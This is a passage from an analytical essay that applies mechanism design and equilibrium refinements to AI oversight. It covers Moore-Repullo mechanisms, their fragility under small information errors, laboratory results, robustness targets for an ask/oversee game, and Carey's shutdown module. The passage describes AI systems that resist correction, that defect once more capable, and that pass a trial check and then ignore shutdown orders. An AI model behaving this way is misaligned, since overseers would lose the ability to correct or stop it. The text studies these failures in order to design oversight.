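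The opposing view is that corrigibility erodes, because an AI with almost any other goal has a reason to protect that goal from change. Any training that strengthens such a goal would then make the AI harder to correct.

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose each round of correction removes a fifth of the AI's remaining error, further training adds 0.01, and the AI accepts correction only while its error is below 0.1. Any error that starts below 0.1 then settles at 0.05. If training adds 0.03 per round instead, even an AI that starts with no error passes 0.1 in the fifth round, and correction stops. The basin exists only in the first case, although the AI's threshold for accepting correction is the same in both.

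Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a different objection. An AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Yudkowsky would therefore not rely on corrigibility unless it were simple enough for people to formalise and check. Christiano replies that the principle would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being an explicit rule for it to reconsider. He also expects a more capable AI to be better at predicting what its overseer would object to, so he thinks success with earlier systems would be good evidence about later ones.

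## Can refinement criteria serve as design targets?

An equilibrium refinement is a precise test of the kind Yudkowsky wanted, so a designer could try to build a game in which only safe behaviour passes it. Economists have tried something similar in mechanism design, the study of how to choose a game's rules to produce a particular result.

### A game in which only honesty is subgame perfect

The parties to a contract often know something that a court cannot verify, such as the quality of a product. Moore and Repullo (1988) showed how to make them reveal it. Their method takes at most three stages and works for almost any rule linking facts to outcomes. It usually requires only that the parties care about something like money.

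*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which a good is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. The price should equal that value, and both players know the quality.

1. The buyer announces "high" and pays 14, or announces "low".
2. After "low", the seller either accepts a price of 10 or challenges the announcement.
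3. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If he does, the seller gets the fine too. If he refuses, the seller also pays 9, and each player gets the good with probability one half.

If the quality is high and the buyer says "low", the seller can challenge him. Buying is then worth 14 − 6 = 8 to him and refusing is worth 7, so he buys. The seller gets 15 by challenging and 10 otherwise, so she challenges, and the buyer ends up with −1 instead of the 0 he would have got by being honest. If the quality is low and the buyer says so, he would refuse after a challenge, because a 50% chance of getting the good is worth 5 to him and buying it is worth 4. A challenge would leave the seller with −4 instead of 10, so she doesn't challenge. Honesty is the only subgame perfect equilibrium in both cases.

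In an oversight version, an AI might report whether a task is risky and the overseer could challenge the report, with penalties for false reports and groundless challenges.

### How small doubts break it

Aghion and colleagues then give each player a signal about the quality that is almost always right, with the buyer's signal far more reliable than the seller's. Suppose an honest buyer says "low" to a seller whose own signal was high. If the two qualities are equally likely and the error parameter is 1 percent, the seller should be 99.5 percent sure that the quality is low, so she doesn't challenge. But then a buyer who knows the quality is high can say "low" and save 4. The more honest buyers are, the less reason sellers have to challenge them. With such signals, no sequence of equilibria approaches honesty as the errors shrink, even if players can randomise.

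A slightly different pattern of errors adds a bad equilibrium, in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. If she did, he would conclude that she had seen a low signal and refuse to buy, and she would lose money.

That conclusion is strange for a buyer whose own signal was high. With the same 1 percent parameter, he must think that a seller with a low signal is about 200 times more likely to challenge by mistake than one with a high signal. Yet a refused challenge leaves the seller with −4 after a low signal and −2 after a high one, so he must expect the more damaging mistake to be far more common. Sequential equilibrium allows this because it accepts any pattern of trembles.

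The general result depends on a property called Maskin monotonicity. A rule has this property if it keeps selecting an outcome whenever the facts change without lowering that outcome in anyone's ranking. The pricing rule doesn't have it. When the quality is low, the rule selects a sale at 10. If the quality rises, the buyer likes that sale more and the seller likes it just as much, but the rule now sets the price at 14.

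Aghion and colleagues prove that if a finite mechanism uses subgame perfection to implement a rule that is not Maskin monotonic, some arbitrarily small information errors give the mechanism a bad sequential equilibrium. For example, the outcome of honest play when quality is low is also a Nash equilibrium outcome when quality is high. Subgame perfection rules out that outcome when quality is high only because of what players would do in situations they never reach, and a slight doubt about the facts can change that behavior.

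The usual goal of oversight, to stop harmful actions and allow safe ones, is Maskin monotonic because the overseer's preference between stopping and going ahead changes with the facts. The theorem therefore does not rule out a robust design. For monotonic rules, Aghion and colleagues suggest a mechanism with at least one strict Nash equilibrium and no bad Nash equilibria. Under the information errors they consider, the facts remain common p-belief with p close to 1, which is enough to preserve a strict equilibrium.

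Beside the lava, ask/oversee is a strict equilibrium, but play/trust is also a Nash equilibrium, and a bad one. This problem comes from the interface rather than the goal. If the human could override an AI that plays, she would prefer to oversee whatever the AI did. The AI would then play, and the only equilibrium would avert the harm, with a payoff of −0.1. Overman and Bayati leave out such overrides because they model settings where forced intervention is too expensive or impossible.

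A more modest change is to let the human see the request before she decides. Play/trust then fails subgame perfection but remains a Nash equilibrium. An information error can restore it. If the human might be wrong about the lava, an unexpected request could convince her that the square is safe, so she would trust the AI, and the AI would have no reason to ask. But if she is wrong only 1 percent of the time, she would have to believe that accidental requests are about 49,000 times more likely on safe squares than on lava. A designer could reasonably ignore an equilibrium that requires such a belief, even though it passes the formal test.

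### When players know what they want

Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, argue that this class of information errors is too broad, because people usually know their own preferences and are slightly unsure only about other people's. If errors are limited to that kind, any rule that works in a two-stage mechanism with sequential moves is robust, even if it is not monotonic. Mechanisms with more stages are often not robust to these errors.

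In their example, a firm offers a high or a low wage, and the worker accepts or declines. Workers with good alternatives decline the low wage. The firm has a nearly reliable signal of which type of worker it faces. Suppose the two types are equally common, an accepted low wage saves the firm 10, and a refusal loses it 100. When the signal indicates that the worker will accept the low wage, the firm should offer it as long as the signal is wrong less than about 9 percent of the time. The equilibrium therefore hardly changes when the signal is slightly unreliable.

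If the firm instead knows more than the worker about the worker's alternatives, there is a second equilibrium in which the firm always offers the high wage. A worker who received a low offer would suspect that better work was available elsewhere and decline it.

In the three-stage Moore-Repullo example, exact knowledge of his own value does not keep the buyer honest, because the seller would then trust his announcement even more and have even less reason to challenge a lie.

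The reply helps with only some oversight decisions. An overseer approving a purchase probably knows how much she wants to spend, but one approving a piece of code may depend on the AI to know whether it will delete her files, so the AI's request changes her view of what she wants. Eccles and Wegner find that bad equilibria arise in just this situation, when the second player learns about her own preferences from the first player's move.

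### What happened in the laboratory

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a three-stage mechanism on 348 students in Melbourne. A container was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, who announced its value as "high" or "low". The price was half the announced value. The seller could challenge either announcement. If the seller did, the buyer was fined 25 and offered the container at a new price, which was 75 if he had said "high" and 25 if he had said "low". If the buyer refused this offer, the seller also paid 25 and nobody got the container.

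With perfect information, the later stages went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged over 90 percent of lies and under 5 percent of truthful announcements. Buyers accepted over 90 percent of counter-offers after a lie and none after the truth. Even so, buyers with a valuable container lied more than 30 percent of the time. When the players' signals were right 90 or 95 percent of the time, lying rose by 15 to 25 percentage points and did not decline with experience. Buyers lied about as often when signals were right 99 percent of the time as when they were right 95 percent of the time.

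Given how often sellers challenged under perfect information, a buyer with a valuable container could expect at least 32 from honesty and at most 24 from lying. Most buyers, including most of those who told the truth, nevertheless believed that lying paid more. They feared that the seller would challenge an honest announcement, which would leave them with −25. The experimenters attribute much of the honesty they saw to a preference for honesty itself.

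The p-dominance threshold helps explain these results. Honesty gives the buyer 15 more than lying if the seller plays her part by accepting the truth and challenging lies, but 85 less if she does the opposite. Honesty is therefore his best choice only if he is at least 85 percent sure that she will play her part. The experimenters also tried a simpler version in which the seller could not challenge a "high" announcement, which lowers the threshold to 62.5 percent with the same payoffs. In that version, lying fell sharply when information was perfect but remained common when signals were noisy.

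Resentment can also undermine a mechanism. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines led people to retaliate against legitimate challenges. Estimates from a related experiment suggest that a buyer will give up 17 to 46 cents to destroy a dollar of the seller's money. In the example with values of 14 and 10, a buyer caught lying can refuse the offer at a loss of 1 to himself and 17 to the seller, or about 6 cents per dollar. Many buyers would probably retaliate at that price, and sellers would learn not to challenge. In the Melbourne experiment, revenge was deliberately expensive, at 60 cents per dollar. A redesigned mechanism that took retaliation into account achieved high rates of honesty.

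*Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) reports more success with two-stage mechanisms in which players report simultaneously. The theory behind them does not depend on how players revise their beliefs after a surprise. These mechanisms tolerate small information errors when players know their own values, and one performed well in the laboratory with both complete and incomplete information.

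In *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012) show that if players prefer honesty even very slightly, and the mechanism can punish them separately, two rounds of deleting strictly dominated strategies are enough to implement any rule. Training might give an AI such a preference, but if the preference is tiny, a slightly larger error in the AI's reward could reverse the deletion that depends on it.

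### Four targets for an oversight game

The table compares four tests that a designer might try to pass, and whether play/trust beside the lava also passes them.

| Target | What the designer must know | Errors it covers | Does play/trust pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trembling-hand perfection | Every action and payoff, including exact ties | At least one pattern of vanishing slips | Yes |
| Minimum margin | Payoffs in equilibrium and after each solo deviation | Payoff errors below half the margin | Only if the minimum is 0.1 or less |
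| Low p-dominance threshold | The same, plus payoffs when the other side fails to play its part | Doubts about the other side | No |
| Highest shared potential | A payoff function both sides really share, including every serious harm | Doubts about the other side | No |

In a two-player payoff table, you can check whether an equilibrium is perfect just by looking for weakly dominated strategies. Finding a perfect equilibrium in a game with many steps is harder. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* reviews methods for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Early methods solve a linear program that gives every action a minimum probability, but this minimum may have to be smaller than standard software can handle. A later method solves a series of ordinary linear programs, but it does not scale to very large games, such as the closing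 stages of a hand of Texas hold'em.

The paper's own algorithm works through the game tree repeatedly, which makes it easier to scale. It adds small trembles to the game and a term that keeps the equilibrium unique, then removes that term faster than the trembles. The algorithm provably converges to a perfect equilibrium. On a standard set of poker-like games, it had far lower average regret across all decision points than several algorithms designed only to find a Nash equilibrium.

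The convergence proof requires a zero-sum game, which oversight games rarely are. Exact perfection may also be the wrong goal. Two algorithms from 2017 keep the trembles at a fixed size and so find only approximate refinements. For oversight, a fixed size may be better, because trembles at a realistic rate can rule out play/trust even when vanishingly small ones cannot.

A margin is easier to estimate. Developers can force each deviation in simulation and compare the average payoffs, although rare harms will need many runs. Deciding what counts as a large margin is harder. Multiplying every payoff by ten raises the margin of ask/oversee from 49.9 to 499 without changing anyone's incentives. A minimum margin is therefore meaningful only relative to the likely size of the reward error, which designers have to estimate separately.

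A p-dominance threshold stays the same when the payoffs are rescaled, and developers can compare it with observed behaviour. But a low threshold only keeps the AI asking its overseer, even one as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, so developers would need a separate target for how often the overseer stops real harm.

In a small game, designers can find the highest shared potential by comparing every joint outcome, but in a large one, training may stop at a worse equilibrium. Overman and Bayati treat the shared potential as a specification for the interface. The designer lists the unsafe actions and sets the penalties for harm, asking and overseeing. This target is practical because the designer doesn't need to know the AI's original reward. However, Ui's theorem implies that the resulting equilibrium is robust even if the list omits unsafe actions.

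The specification also leaves out how well the AI does its task. Overman and Bayati prove that if each correction loses at most ε of expected task value, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 and a loss of 0.1 per correction, the bound is 10, equal to the gridworld's reward for reaching the goal. The bound covers the worst case, a correction at every step, so the usual loss should be much smaller. If oversight shuts the system down instead of correcting it, the bound applies only where shutdown is nearly as good as continuing.

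### When a larger penalty backfires

A larger penalty for harm widens the margin of ask/oversee, lowers its thresholds and increases its lead in shared payoff. It also makes the AI ask more often. If an action has a probability r of causing harm, asking and overseeing together lower the payoff by 0.2 and avert an expected loss of 50r, so they are worthwhile when r exceeds 0.2/50 = 0.004.

At that level of risk, each player's threshold is 50 percent. For any r, the two thresholds add up to less than 100 percent exactly when the precautions are jointly worthwhile. So in this game, the robustness condition from Kajii and Morris and the shared-potential target select the same squares.

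Raising the penalty from 50 to 500 lowers the threshold beside certain lava from 0.2 to 0.02 percent, but it also makes the AI start asking once r reaches 0.0004 (0.04 percent). Designers cannot get one effect without the other, because the risk at which the AI starts asking is always the sum of the two thresholds beside certain lava. Dividing the penalties for asking and overseeing by ten would have the same result.

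An example with illustrative numbers shows how this affects an overseer. An AI takes 1,000 actions a day. Ten have a 5 percent chance of causing harm, 290 have a 0.1 percent chance and 700 have a 0.01 percent chance. The AI asks the overseer about every action for which reliable oversight would be worthwhile. In the last column, the overseer stops 17 percent of harmful actions among her first 50 requests and 5 percent after that, roughly as in Anthropic's experiment, and the requests arrive in random order.

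| Penalty for harm | AI asks from a risk of | Requests per day | Harms averted per day if she never tires | Harms averted per day if she tires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4% | 10 | 0.50 | 0.085 |
| 500 | 0.04% | 300 | 0.79 | 0.055 |
| 5,000 | 0.004% | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.048 |

As the penalty rises, an overseer who never tires averts more harm, but one who tires averts less. Even the tireless overseer may be doing too much. If the harm is correctly valued at 50, the 290 extra requests in the second row take up attention worth 58 to avert an expected loss of 14.5.

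An AI that tracked her attention would correct some of this. With a penalty of 500, it would ask about a 0.1 percent risk only if it expected oversight more than 20 percent of the time. But the AI would have to model her fatigue accurately, which adds another source of specification error.

Overman and Bayati faced the same trade-off when they set the penalties for their language-model tasks. With a penalty of 3 per precaution, asking at each of the roughly ten steps would subtract about 30, the full reward for success. Their theorem gives only a minimum for the harm penalty, and the practical maximum depends on how much attention the overseer can give.

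### Relying on one small module

All four targets need a payoff table that is roughly right. The small, verified shutdown module that Carey prefers is meant to work even when that table is badly wrong.

Carey considers whether the AI could detect its own errors instead. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that an AI follow human instructions for a trial period, then act on its own judgement only if its model has predicted those instructions well. Carey imagines an AI whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The AI predicts the human's choices perfectly and passes the check, but whenever it chooses the combined action itself, it carries out the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the AI could ignore shutdown orders forever.

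Carey says the AI should have no incentive to avoid or remove the module, and some small incentive to keep it. Both conditions should hold even if the reward function, the AI's prior beliefs or its list of available actions is wrong. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework, but does not do so.

The small incentive replaces the exact tie that made utility indifference fragile with a margin. How large the incentive must be depends on the error. In Carey's sign-error game, the faulty AI values the risky action at up to 54 and thinks there is less than a 1 percent chance that the human will order a shutdown at random, so avoiding the button is worth at most 0.54 to it. If the detour offers no other benefit, a penalty of 0.54 for taking it would keep the AI where the button works. This assumes that the designers foresaw the detour and that the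 bug left the penalty intact. If the bug had made the risky action seem worth 5,400, the penalty would have to be 54.
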